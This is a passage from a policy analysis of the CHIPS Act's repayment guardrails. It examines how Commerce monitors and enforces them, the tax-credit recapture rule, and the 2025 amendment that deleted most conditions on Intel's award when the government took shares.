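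Interest runs only from the date of the final notice of violation. A company that receives $1 billion in 2026 and a final notice in 2032 would owe $1 billion, with no interest for the six years in between. At an illustrative rate of 4% a year, simple interest for that period would have come to $240 million. Even a company that repays in full has therefore had an interest-free loan. Asking for reconsideration delays the start of interest a little further.

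The department can act sooner on money it has not yet paid. Under either guardrail, it can suspend payments as soon as it makes an initial finding, before the company can ask for reconsideration. By April 2026, the department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in direct funding, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). Intel had received its entire award of nearly $7.9 billion. The other recipients together had received only about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22%. For most of them, withholding money would still give the department more leverage than asking for it back.

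### Late projects and milestone payments

A recipient can also owe money for reasons that have nothing to do with China. The Act makes progressive recovery mandatory when a project misses its dates for starting or finishing. As GAO explains, the contracts use three kinds of date:

- The anticipated completion date is when the parties expect the company to reach a milestone or finish the project. Missing it does not cost the company its payment.
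- The due date, or "longstop date", is the last day on which the company can complete a milestone and still collect the payment attached to it.
- The clawback date is the last day for completing the whole project. If the company misses it, the department may demand back money it has already paid.

Milestones include constructing a building, installing equipment and reaching a minimum level of production. By April 2026, eleven recipients had completed 24 milestones, about half by the anticipated date and all by the due date. Another 125 were in progress. Nine of these were behind the anticipated schedule, but none had reached its due date. (GAO left Intel out of these figures because the government had removed its remaining milestones.) None of these companies had yet lost a milestone payment for being late, so it is unclear how the department would treat a company that missed a due date.

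The Act allows the Secretary to waive recovery for a late project after formally determining that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause. The Secretary must also notify Congress. But the parties can avoid the need for a waiver by changing the dates, so a clawback date holds only if the department refuses to move it. One recipient amended all three kinds of date across two projects and now expects to finish both two years later than first agreed. It told GAO that it had delayed them to add a project elsewhere that it could bring online sooner. The department may have had good reason to agree, but the delay was a business decision, not the result of an unforeseeable event.

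### Misused money and changes of ownership

Recipients can spend award money only on the purposes in the Act, mainly facilities and equipment, site development, workforce training and certain operating costs. They can't use it for dividends or share buybacks, or to buy goods or services from a foreign entity of concern. A company could still buy back shares with its own cash, so the department asked applicants to describe their buyback plans for the next five years and gave preference to those that promised to limit buybacks.

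If a recipient breaks the terms of its award, including any binding promises from its application, the department can withhold payments, end the award or claw back money, according to the 2023 fact sheet from CHIPS for America. It can also begin proceedings to exclude the company from federal awards and contracts. Under the fact sheet, these remedies apply only "where appropriate", so an official can start with a small one, but the starting point for a breach of the guardrails is recovery of the full award.

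Neither the Act nor the guardrails rule requires repayment when a recipient is sold to a new owner (a change of control). The government has to negotiate that requirement in the individual award contract if it wants one. A sale could still put an award at risk indirectly. A corporate buyer that acquired at least 80% of a recipient would generally join its affiliated group, so the buyer's later expansion of its own Chinese plant could trigger the Expansion Clawback. If a foreign plant listed in the required agreement changes owners, the company and the Secretary can amend the agreement to reflect the change.

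### Profit-sharing and the power to amend

A recipient with a profit-sharing term pays the government when its project does better than expected, even if it has broken no promise. The department calls this "upside sharing" and made it a standard requirement for awards above $150 million, with waivers only in exceptional cases. The applicant forecasts its returns, and if the actual returns exceed the forecast by more than an agreed threshold, the government receives part of the excess. Each contract has its own threshold and formula.

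According to GAO, the purpose of the profit-sharing terms was to get honest forecasts, not to raise money. The Commerce Department used companies' forecasts to decide how much support a project needed, which gave applicants a reason to understate their profits. With a profit-sharing term, a company that understated them too far might later have to hand over some of the gain. By July 2025, 27 of the 40 projects had such a term. The department later removed it from two projects and revised it for a third.

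These changes were part of a broader renegotiation in which the department amended its agreements with 14 recipients between January 2025 and April 2026. Some amendments removed the child care requirements. The child care and profit-sharing terms were the department's own policy, so it could drop them once the company agreed. It has less freedom with the guardrails, because Congress required every recipient to accept them. A safety obligation that existed only in an AI company's contract would be as easy to remove as the child care terms.

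### The tax credit's separate rule

Companies that claim the chip tax credit under section 48D of the tax code face a similar repayment rule, called recapture. Much the same transactions that the Expansion Clawback forbids trigger recapture, with a similar exemption for legacy chips. Under the IRS's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024), the company's tax bill for the year of the transaction rises by the full credit it received on the property concerned. The company can avoid this by showing that it dropped the transaction within 45 days of a government notice. It also can't claim new credit for the year of such a transaction. The tax code has no counterpart to the Technology Clawback, so forbidden research does not put the credit at risk.

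This rule's ten years run from the day the subsidized property enters service, so a company that equips a plant in stages starts a new period with each stage. Suppose it receives an award in December 2024, installs its first machines in 2027 and adds more in 2030. The Expansion Clawback ends in December 2034, but the credit on the first machines stays at risk until 2037 and the credit on the later ones until 2040. If the company expanded in China in 2038, it would lose only the credit on the later machines. Machines may enter service years after construction begins, so some of these periods will last well beyond the end of the grant program.

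The tax credit is often worth more than the award. According to GAO, the credit is 35% for property that enters service after 2025 and 25% for earlier property. Even if only half of a project's spending qualified at the 35% rate, the credit would equal 17.5% of total spending, which is more than an award like Samsung's, at 12.8% of planned investment.

Recapture is also simpler to collect because it increases a tax bill, so the IRS can use its usual powers to assess and collect tax instead of enforcing a contract. The increase applies to the year of the transaction, not the years in which the company claimed the credit, so the company again has interest-free use of the money in the meantime. PwC's *Final regulations are issued on Section 48D credit* points out that the general recapture rule for investment credits also applies to the chip credit. That rule takes back a declining share of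 a credit if the company sells the property or stops using it for its qualifying purpose within five years.

A chipmaker with both an award and a tax credit could face two proceedings over one plant in China. Commenters on the guardrails rule asked for a single tribunal staffed by the Commerce and Treasury Departments, or at least a common review process. Commerce said it would consider the tribunal and had matched its definitions to Treasury's as far as possible. The remedies still differ because Congress gave the IRS no equivalent of the mitigation agreement. A company that persuaded Commerce to waive repayment of its award could still have to repay its tax credit.

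## How Commerce oversees the guardrails and whether it has enforced them

The repayment procedure works only if the Commerce Department learns of an actual or planned breach. In 2023 the department expected this to be cheap and fairly easy. Since then the office that manages the awards has lost more than half of its staff, and there is no public record of any company repaying money for breaching a guardrail.

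### What the department expected

In the impact analysis published with the final rule, the Department of Commerce estimated that the guardrails would affect fewer than ten companies, because few likely applicants had chip plants in countries of concern. It assumed at most ten notices of planned expansions a year. Two senior analysts and two licensing officers or engineers would each spend 20 hours on a notice, at $137 an hour including overheads and benefits:

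10 notices × 4 staff × 20 hours × $137 = $109,600 a year

The department rounded this to $110,000. The 800 hours are less than half of one full-time employee's working year. By comparison, the incentives program had allotted $753 million to administrative expenses by January 2025, according to *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, a status report from the department's Office of Inspector General.

The Commerce Department expected "few, if any" violations, since a company would risk its award and its reputation. It did not estimate what enforcement would cost if a violation occurred. It thought monitoring would cost little because a new production line needs expensive equipment and several years to start operating, and the trade press follows such investments closely.

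Commerce also acknowledged that demanding money back might affect a company's willingness or ability to keep building its American plants. But it thought a chipmaker was very unlikely to abandon a plant, because most of the cost comes before production starts and customers often order capacity in advance. If that is right, the department can enforce the guardrails without losing the plants it has subsidized, and a half-built plant gives a recipient less bargaining power than it might seem.

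No member of the public commented on the analysis, though parts of it conflict with what the department and the industry said elsewhere. The department assumed a company would need only two hours to prepare a notice because it would already have the information. For a new legacy plant, that information includes where the chips will be used, which the industry had called close to impossible to trace. Checking the company's answer could be just as hard. Ebrahimi asked whether the Chinese government might obstruct companies that tried to trace their chips. If it did, the department would have even less to check.

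The analysis also barely covers the cost of policing the Technology Clawback, although joint research is much harder to spot than a new plant. One commenter warned the department that China could easily set up "small, not genuinely independent R&D entities" that would be hard to track, and that the government would need more resources to keep its lists current. The department replied that it expected recipients to check their own partners, which leaves much of the work to the companies the ban is meant to restrain.

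### Fewer staff and more recipients

Commerce OIG's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) found that the CHIPS program had beaten its recruitment targets but had no comprehensive plan for the workforce it would need. Reuters' *US CHIPS Act office lays off about a third of its staff* reported that the CHIPS Program Office dismissed about 40 people in March 2025, roughly a third of its staff, a week after some 20 others had left under the government's deferred resignation program. Those figures suggest that the office had around 120 to 140 employees before the departures.

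More employees left later, and by December 2025 the office had lost more than half of its staff during the year, according to Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025). If the estimate from the Reuters figures is about right, fewer than 70 of them remained.

The cuts came just after the office had signed most of its contracts. It announced 18 awards, worth up to $30.5 billion, between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025. Commerce OIG warned that finalizing so many agreements so quickly raised the risk of insufficient checks, gaps in compliance and a need to amend awards later. It also thought oversight could be less consistent and less transparent because most of the funding came through a flexible type of agreement exempt from many federal procurement rules.

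GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the department had made awards to 24 companies for 49 projects by July 2026, up from 19 companies and 40 projects a year earlier. Several of the new recipients mine or refine materials and may never want a chip plant in China, but the ban on shared technology also applies to them.

The office may still be watching for breaches despite losing staff. Even a much smaller office could handle ten notices a year, and this one no longer has to negotiate dozens of large awards at once. The loss probably matters more for checks the office must start without a notice, such as comparing a company's building plans with the capacity recorded in its agreement or looking into a research partner's owners. A short-staffed office can easily postpone these checks because no company is waiting for an answer.

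A March 2025 executive order also placed the office under the United States Investment Accelerator, a Commerce Department office set up to attract and speed up investments of more than $1 billion. Officials there may have to investigate a company whose next American factory they are trying to secure. This conflict existed before the order because the department already had both roles, but the Accelerator's main purpose is to bring in investment.

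### What the department and its auditors check

The office checks building progress fairly closely. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) reports that companies had submitted 35 payment requests by July 2025, of which the department had verified 18 and was still reviewing 17. When GAO later compared 24 milestone payments with the contracts, 18 matched. Five were an average of $15.4 million lower than the contracts specified, and one was $9 million higher. GAO said these differences can have valid causes, such as a change in a project's costs.

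This system works partly because a company has an incentive to send in evidence when it wants its next payment. A company that has broken a guardrail has the opposite incentive, since it gains nothing by reporting the violation. A good record of checking milestones is therefore weak evidence that the office would detect a forbidden expansion or research project.

Less is public about how Commerce monitors recipients for security problems. Before making awards, officials examined applicants' foreign ties, suppliers and cybersecurity. They told GAO that after making awards, they coordinated with Justice Department programs to monitor recipients and projects for national security threats. Some award agreements also encourage companies to build a relationship with the FBI and join its programs for sharing intelligence with businesses. These contacts could produce the kind of tip that starts a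 review of forbidden research, but GAO does not describe any routine inspection of recipients' plants or laboratories abroad.

Recipients must also keep records of transactions that involve a material expansion in a country of concern and of any deal already under review. The Department of Commerce first proposed that they keep records of every "significant transaction", but narrowed the requirement after companies objected. A company that decides a project is too small to count as a material expansion may therefore have no duty under the rule to keep the records that would show whether it was right.

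Congress gave the inspector general a wider role than checking how recipients spend the money. Commerce OIG lists audits that the Act requires on, among other things:

- whether recipients received sufficient guidance about a violation of the required agreement;
- whether the Secretary told Congress about violations in time;
- whether the Secretary properly reviewed companies that relied on the exceptions.

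Together these audits could show whether the guardrails work in practice, but the inspector general started with eligibility. That first required audit began in February 2025 and covers matters such as recipients' investment commitments, finances and supply chain security. The Act gave the office $5 million a year for this oversight only through fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The expansion ban on the awards signed in late 2024 runs until late 2034, so audits in most of those years will depend on other funding.

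The department's financial controls also have a gap. FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, reported that GAO had compared the CHIPS fund with the White House budget office's recommendations and found that the department followed all of them except the one on evaluating audits, including recovery audits, which look for money that the government should not have paid out. That finding concerns payment errors and fraud more than expansion in China, but it suggests that the program was less developed at recovering money than at awarding it.

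### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of the department recovering, reducing or suspending an award because a recipient breached either guardrail. No such case appears in GAO's reports of December 2025 and August 2026 or in the inspector general's reports of June and December 2025. A search of press coverage also found none, and it found no count of the notices companies have filed, the reviews the department has opened or the mitigation agreements it has signed.

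None of these reports was designed to test compliance with the guardrails, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In 2026 GAO examined the status of awards, the department's use of other federal programs and the research program. Its 2025 report covered how the department chose projects and set the size of awards. In that report, GAO also counts the dates for starting and finishing a project as "guardrails", so a future headline about a "guardrail clawback" could refer to a factory that was behind schedule.

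A completed recovery would be hard to hide, since the inspector general's duties are written on the assumption that the Secretary tells Congress about violations, and a listed company would probably have to tell its shareholders about a billion-dollar debt. An inquiry that ended before a recovery might never become public. For example, a company might drop a planned cleanroom in China after officials asked about it, in which case the guardrail would have worked as Congress intended.

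### Five recipients with plants in China

Intel, TSMC, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, which all have plants in China, held about 84% of the direct funding awarded by July 2025, according to GAO's figures.

| Recipient | Direct funding | Loans | Main chip operations in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.87 billion | None | Packaging and testing in Chengdu |
| TSMC | $6.57 billion | $5 billion | Logic chips in Nanjing and Shanghai |
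| Micron | $6.44 billion | None | Packaging and testing in Xi'an |
| Samsung | $4.75 billion | None | Flash memory in Xi'an |
| SK Hynix | $0.46 billion | $0.5 billion | DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian |

Two of them began visible expansions shortly before their awards. Micron announced in June 2023 that it would invest 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in Xi'an. It broke ground on a new building there in March 2024 and received its award that December. Intel said in October 2024 that it would enlarge its Chengdu site, about a month before its award became final. The rule counts packaging as chip manufacturing, so either project could have violated it if work had started after the award.

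The department may also have recorded each site's planned capacity in the company's agreement, but neither GAO nor the inspector general reports what capacity it recorded for the two sites. The timing fits a rush to build before the ban, but it also fits ordinary business plans that took little account of the ban. *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece co-written by a Heritage Foundation analyst, criticized Intel's reliance on packaging plants in China but did not allege a breach. It noted that China provided 27% of Intel's 2023 revenue.

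In March 2025, three months after receiving its CHIPS money, SK Hynix completed the last stage of its purchase of Intel's flash memory business, including a plant in Dalian, China. It had agreed to the deal in 2020. The purchase probably didn't breach the guardrails either. Ebrahimi reports that the department let recipients complete purchases and sales of Chinese plants agreed before their awards, after the industry warned that some of these deals might be impossible to reverse.

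None of the five is known to have cancelled a Chinese project because of the guardrails. Export controls could also explain any such cancellation, because they too restrict what these companies can do in China. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to send chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. For memory chips, the export controls and the guardrails use the same thresholds to separate advanced chips from legacy ones.

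Samsung and SK Hynix at first had standing permission to bring equipment into their Chinese plants without separate licenses. In August 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that this permission would end on 31 December. It said it would license equipment to keep existing plants running but did not intend to license equipment to expand or upgrade them. It later gave both companies annual approvals for 2026.

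That licensing policy was stricter than the guardrails for the Korean companies' advanced memory plants. The guardrails allow such a plant to grow by 5% through new space and by any amount through better tools, while the licensing policy ruled out both. A company may have stayed within the guardrails at these sites because it could not get the machines needed to exceed them.

The guardrails probably restrict companies more than export controls do at packaging plants and at plants making older chips, where companies can buy much ordinary equipment without a special license. Intel's plant in Chengdu, Micron's in Xi'an and TSMC's older lines in Shanghai are therefore better places to look for the guardrails' effect. The department can relax a licensing policy quickly, but the expansion ban lasts ten years, so the guardrails could become the main restraint on the Korean companies' advanced plants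 if Washington eased its export controls.

### Why an empty record is hard to read

The lack of enforcement cases so far has three possible explanations. The guardrails may be deterring companies, the department may be failing to notice breaches, or companies may have no wish to expand in China, or no way to get the equipment to do so, even without the guardrails. Because any of these would result in no cases, their absence gives little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

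It is also early. In December 2026, most of the awards were about two years old, and the expansion ban had eight years left. A new chip plant takes several years to build, so few companies would have had time to plan and complete a prohibited one even if they had wanted to.

How much the lack of reported breaches shows depends partly on the kind of breach. A recipient could hardly build an entire new plant in China unnoticed, so the lack of any such report is fair evidence that no recipient has built one, though it does not show why. Smaller additions are harder for outsiders to judge. A journalist might report a new hall at an existing plant but would not normally know the plant's recorded capacity, which is needed to tell whether the hall expands it by more than 5%. The lack of reported breaches involving joint research shows very little, because outsiders would seldom see one.

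The department could easily provide better evidence by publishing the number of notices it receives each year, without naming the companies. Recipients must give notice even of significant expansions that the exceptions allow, so a company that takes the rules seriously should file a notice whenever it enlarges a legacy plant. Regular notices would suggest that recipients were following the procedure. A count of zero, alongside press reports of recipients enlarging legacy plants in China, would suggest that they were ignoring it or that the department had set the threshold for a significant transaction very high. The number of reviews opened without a notice would show how much the department investigates on its own. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could require more frequent reports on award negotiations and the checks that precede an award, and Congress could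 ask for these figures too.

### The money the department did take back

The department has recovered CHIPS money, but not for a breach of the guardrails. Its largest recovery involved Natcast, a nonprofit created to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body that Congress had told the department to establish. Natcast's agreements, signed between November 2023 and January 2025, were worth $7.4 billion, which came from the Act's research funds, not from the money for chip plants.

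In August 2025 the Commerce Department notified Natcast in writing that its award was void. According to GAO, the reason was the Government Corporation Control Act, which forbids an agency to set up a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorized it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had earlier told Commerce that creating Natcast was lawful, but then concluded that its reasoning had been wrong.

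Natcast laid off all its employees and closed in September. The department reclaimed most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for expenses such as leases. On this legal theory, the government had lacked the power to make the agreement, so the department did not have to find that Natcast had broken its promises or go through the guardrails' review procedure.

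The speed of the recovery is weak evidence of how a guardrail case would go. Natcast was a new organization that depended on the government and had not yet spent most of its award. Samsung or Micron could afford a long dispute, and either might already have spent its award on buildings and machinery by the time the department accused it of a breach. The legal argument would also be hard to apply to them, because Congress expressly authorized awards to private chipmakers.

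The department ended or stalled other research awards because they did not fit the new administration's priorities. It terminated a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, another nonprofit, "for convenience", which did not require it to show fault. It paid another recipient about $11.3 million for milestones completed through April 2025 but nothing for those completed over the next ten months, and the recipient stopped work in February 2026.

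None of these cases involved the contracts for chip plants, but a company negotiating one would notice them. The threat of having to repay an award encourages a company to keep its promises only if it expects that keeping them will let it keep the money. A recipient that has met its milestones and still hasn't been paid has less reason to turn down a profitable deal to protect its award.

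## What happened to Intel's conditions when the government took shares

In August 2025 the US government turned the unpaid part of Intel's award into a purchase of about 10% of the company's shares. Five days after signing that deal, the Commerce Department and Intel amended the award contract, deleting most of its conditions but leaving both guardrails in the text. Intel has published the original contract and the amendment, so outsiders can check which conditions remain and whether they still bind the company.

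### From a signed award to a share deal

Intel signed its award contract on 25 November 2024, for up to $7.865 billion towards projects in Arizona, Oregon, New Mexico and Ohio. According to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, the company had just reported a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion, and its share price had fallen by about 52% since the start of the year. Its chief executive left in early December. That month, its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told investors that the award was "an ironclad agreement" but that the incoming administration might want some adjustment.

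By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and had requested another $850 million that it said it had earned. The department put the rest of the funding on hold while the administration renegotiated CHIPS awards, according to Ars Technica (2026). A former official said some people in the department had doubted whether the government should pay a "failing incumbent". Intel lost another $2.9 billion in the second quarter, and ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025) questioned whether the company could keep meeting the terms of its funding without help.

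On 7 August President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his business ties to China. Tan met Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent four days later, and told Intel's board that he had promised to give up his Chinese holdings. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Zinsner about the government's proposal to take shares. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that include Intel's notes of the call, in which Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, he accepted that they could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive to the company. The directors approved the deal two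 days later.

Intel (2025) told investors that the government would pay it $8.87 billion under the agreement of 22 August. Of this, $5.695 billion was the remainder of the award and $3.17 billion came from Secure Enclave, a separate program under which Intel makes chips for the military. In return, the government received 274.6 million shares at once, and another 158.7 million went into escrow, for release as the Secure Enclave money arrives. The price was about $20.47 a share.

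The government also received a warrant, a right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The stake gives the government little say in how Intel is run. According to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, the government has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters.

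### What the amendment deleted

The amendment of 27 August is attached to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. Its preamble recalls that the department had agreed to release Intel from its obligations "to the maximum extent permissible under Applicable Law". The original terms are in Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), and a comparison of the two documents shows how much the department gave up:

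- It deleted the milestone schedule and the other conditions for payment, and paid the whole $5.695 billion on the day of the amendment.
- It gave up its share of unexpectedly high returns from the projects in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico. The contract had capped this share at 75% of the money paid for each project, or about $4.46 billion in all if the department had paid those awards in full.
- It deleted the annexes on workforce programs and on wages for construction workers. Intel still has to obey the wage laws that apply to it, but the contract no longer has its own terms for enforcing them.
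- It deleted the reporting annex and the section that let officials inspect the books and records of the projects.
- It gave up the right to demand its money back if Intel abandoned a plant. It also deleted a clause that would have made the full amount due at once if Intel went bankrupt.

The department also gave up most of its protection against a change of ownership. Under the original contract, it could demand repayment if a buyer acquired 35% of Intel, or if Intel gave up majority ownership of a foundry company that held a stake in the projects. This right lasted until mid-2031 or the completion of all the projects, whichever came first. Intel could avoid repayment after a sale if the buyer met certain conditions, such as continuing to spend at least $5 billion a year on chip research in the United States. The warrant now covers part of the same risk by letting the government buy more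 shares at $20 each if Intel loses its majority in the foundry business.

Intel can also move money between projects, as long as no project receives more than $3 billion. For example, it could move all $1.5 billion for Ohio to Fab 62, one of its new plants in Arizona, which would raise that plant's award from $1.29 billion to $2.79 billion.

### What stayed in the contract

Some early reports gave the impression that Intel no longer faced any clawback. Notebookcheck, for example, wrote that officials would remove the clawback and profit-sharing provisions attached to the money already paid. Profit sharing did go, but the amendment kept five grounds on which the department can still act against Intel:

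- spending award money on purposes that the contract forbids, such as dividends, share buybacks or a plant outside the United States;
- Intel, or an affiliate with a stake in the projects, becoming a foreign entity of concern or a party barred from dealing with the government;
- failing to complete a project by its clawback date;
- breaching either guardrail;
- failing to carry out the commitments to workers and communities that the Act requires of every applicant.

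Intel told investors that it could have to repay some or all of the award if it breached the remaining obligations. The guardrails are in Annex C of the original contract, which the amendment kept in full along with its remedies. If Intel made a forbidden expansion in China, the department could still demand the full $7.865 billion, including the $2.2 billion it paid before the share deal.

### What the surviving clauses are worth

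Three of the five surviving clauses depend on when Intel completes its projects, and the amendment changed what completion means. Originally, Intel completed a project by meeting its construction and production milestones to the department's satisfaction. Now every project counts as complete on the day Intel's total eligible spending across all projects reaches $7.865 billion, the maximum award. The amendment also counts spending from February 2023 instead of February 2024, adding almost a year of spending.

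Intel certified in August 2025 that it had already spent that much. The contract therefore treats all of its projects as complete, including any plant still under construction. The clawback for late projects remains in the contract, but Intel has already passed the only test it contains. By redefining completion, the department also avoided having to grant a formal waiver and notify Congress.

The new definition also shortens other duties. Under the original contract, each project's "period of performance" ran until five years after completion. The amendment ends that period on the day of completion. Intel's promises about workers and communities and the clause about becoming a foreign entity of concern apply only during this period, so they appear to have expired by the time the amendment took effect.

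The same problem arises with the ban on sharing technology. Annex C applies it during a "Technology Clawback Term", which the original contract defines as ending on the last day of the period of performance. The amendment did not change that definition, but it shortened the period of performance. On a literal reading, the ban ended no later than August 2025, and Intel could now license sensitive technology to a Chinese company without owing anything under this clause, though export controls would still apply.

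Intel and the department may not have intended this. Two days after the amendment, Intel told investors that the restrictions on joint research and licensing "will continue to apply". The department could add that it would make little sense to preserve Annex C in full and end one of its two bans on the same day, although Annex C would still limit expansion without the technology ban. The literal reading could also lead to the absurd result that the ban ended before it began, since the count starts in February 2023 and Intel may have reached $7.865 billion before it signed the original contract. But a company facing a demand for $7.865 billion would make the literal argument, and no court has ruled on it.

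The Expansion Clawback doesn't have this weakness, because its term runs for ten years from the award, until 25 November 2034, whatever happens to the projects. Intel's duties to give notice of planned expansions and to keep records of them are in Annex C itself, so they survived when the department deleted the general reporting terms. Intel must keep records for seven years after a material expansion, and if it fails to do so once a review has begun, the department may take that as evidence of a breach. The ban still limits Intel's plant in Chengdu. However, the government now owns about 10% of Intel, so it would bear roughly a tenth of the cost of any repayment it demanded.

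### Statutory and negotiated terms

The amendment seems to support a rule that conditions written into the Act survive a renegotiation, unlike those an agency adds. The table compares the main terms.

| Condition | Source | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expansion in China | The Act, including the ten-year term | In force until November 2034 |
| Ban on shared technology | The Act, but the contract sets the term | Kept, but may have expired |
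| Repayment for late projects | The Act, but the contract defines completion | Kept, but Intel has already met the test |
| Commitments to workers and communities | The Act, but the contract sets the term | Kept, but appear to have expired |
| Profit sharing | Department policy | Deleted |
| Payment by milestones | Contract | Deleted |
| Repayment after a sale or abandonment | Contract | Deleted |

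The preamble is good evidence that the law determined which conditions remained. If the department had agreed to release Intel as far as the law allowed, it probably kept only the conditions its lawyers thought it could not waive. Similarly, according to Intel's summary for investors, the amendment removed workforce requirements "except as required by law".

But the Act protected the wording of these conditions better than their effect. Congress fixed the length of the expansion ban, which survived intact. Congress left the term of the technology ban and the meaning of completion to be settled elsewhere, so the department and Intel could weaken those conditions by changing a definition. A statute would need to specify the duty, how long it lasts, and what triggers repayment for a condition to survive a renegotiation like this one.

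Politics might also explain why the guardrails survived. Limits on chipmaking in China have support in both parties, and Trump had just attacked Intel's chief executive over his Chinese investments. Releasing the company from its China restrictions in the same month would have been awkward. If so, the department would have kept the guardrails even if they had been department policy rather than law.

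The treatment of two other terms fits the legal explanation better. The department deleted the original contract's section on "prohibited equipment" with the rest of the national security annex, although a national security term should have survived if popularity was what mattered. It kept the commitments to workers and communities, even though this administration had been removing workforce terms such as child care from other awards. The clause about Intel becoming a foreign entity of concern is evidence against the legal explanation, since Intel listed it separately from the requirements of the Act that continued to apply.

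The legal explanation is therefore stronger, but it rests on a single renegotiation, and the two causes are hard to separate because the guardrails' popularity helped get them into the Act. A better test would be an unpopular statutory condition that cost a company a lot of money. The closest examples are the commitments to workers and communities, which formally remained in place but had no practical effect.

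### A return for taxpayers or a rescue

Trump wrote that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion. The government did buy at a discount, and Fortune (2025) put its initial paper gain at $1.9 billion. The argument for the deal is that taxpayers received a tenth of the company in return for grants the government had already promised Intel.

Whether the new terms were a good deal for taxpayers depends on what Intel would have done under the old contract. If Intel had met every milestone, the department would have paid the same $5.695 billion and received no shares, so all it gave up under the new terms was the profit sharing and the other safeguards. If Intel had abandoned a plant or fallen far behind, the department could have withheld some of the money and tried to recover some of what it had already paid. Under the new terms, it paid everything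 at once and can do neither. The department therefore gave up more if Intel's prospects were doubtful in August 2025 than if they were good.

The other view is that the deal rescued a struggling company and released it from its public duties. Intel had lost billions of dollars. It received its money years early and no longer had to finish particular plants to keep it. The shares also did not give the government another way to enforce the old conditions, because it has to vote with the board on most matters. Nancy Tengler, an investment manager quoted by Fortune, saw no benefit to the American taxpayer and doubted that the deal helped the chip industry.

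But the word "rescue" doesn't fit the court documents very well. A company that needs rescuing usually asks for help, whereas here the government demanded shares while withholding money that Intel said it had partly earned. Paisner calls this extortion in the lawsuit. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. But three days after signing, Intel warned investors that the government's stake could have "adverse consequences", according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to US government’s investment* (2025). The deal was probably a forced exchange that also solved a problem for a weak company. Intel had to give up shares it would have preferred to keep, but the department released it from conditions it might have struggled to meet.

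A court could still undo the exchange. Paisner argues that no law allows the government to acquire shares in Intel, which would make the contract void. He sued in a Delaware state court in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear it on 10 December. If the court cancelled the shares, it might also have to decide whether the deleted conditions apply again, because the amendment describes the new terms as part of what Intel received for the shares.

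### Awards for shares in 2026

The department later took equity in other companies. In June 2026 it awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, a startup that uses AI to develop new materials (Stan, 2026, *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*). The company will look for replacements for long-lasting "forever chemicals" used in chipmaking, and for new catalysts, magnets and batteries that depend less on foreign supplies. In return, the government gets a non-voting minority stake, and royalties if the work succeeds. The department had used the same model shortly before in a $2 billion award for quantum computing.

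Royalties serve much the same purpose as the profit sharing that the department dropped for Intel. The government still wants a financial return, but it now seeks one through ownership and sales. *“不要以为这是谈判”，美媒曝光特朗普政府入股英特尔内幕* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of reporting by WIRED, cites a former Commerce official who described a broader change of this kind. The official said that jobs and American competitiveness no longer counted for much in the department's dealings with companies, and that the overriding question was whether a company would pay the government back in cash.

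The letters of intent from the summer of 2026, such as those for GlobalFoundries and Kepler, do not yet bind the companies to the guardrails, because only a required agreement does that.

The guardrails may not apply to every award of this kind. Both are in the section of the U.S. Code that funds plants and equipment, and they apply to awards made under that section, which Intel's contract cites as the legal basis for its award. The Act's research programs come under a different section, so a company funded through them does not appear to be bound by either guardrail unless the department writes equivalent terms into its contract.

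This could matter for SandboxAQ because its award pays for invention, so the ban on joint research would affect it far more than the limit on chip plants would. Even if that ban applied, some of the company's magnets and batteries might not be on the department's list of sensitive technologies. If the award came from research funds, any such restriction would be a negotiated term, as easy to remove as most of Intel's.

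## How repayment clauses have worked in other public programs

No company is known to have repaid CHIPS money for breaching a guardrail, so evidence on how governments use repayment clauses must come from older programs. States have attached repayment terms to job subsidies for decades. The 2009 loans to General Motors and Chrysler and the 2020 payroll support for airlines were closer to rescues, but also came with conditions. Federal agencies have also held rights since 1980 over inventions they fund, but had never exercised those rights as of February 2026.

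### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017 Wisconsin offered Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a large display-panel factory. Local tax incentives and public spending on roads brought the package to more than $4 billion, according to the Office of Gov. Tony Evers (*Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*). Foxconn, which planned to invest $10 billion, would earn the credits by hiring people and investing in the state.

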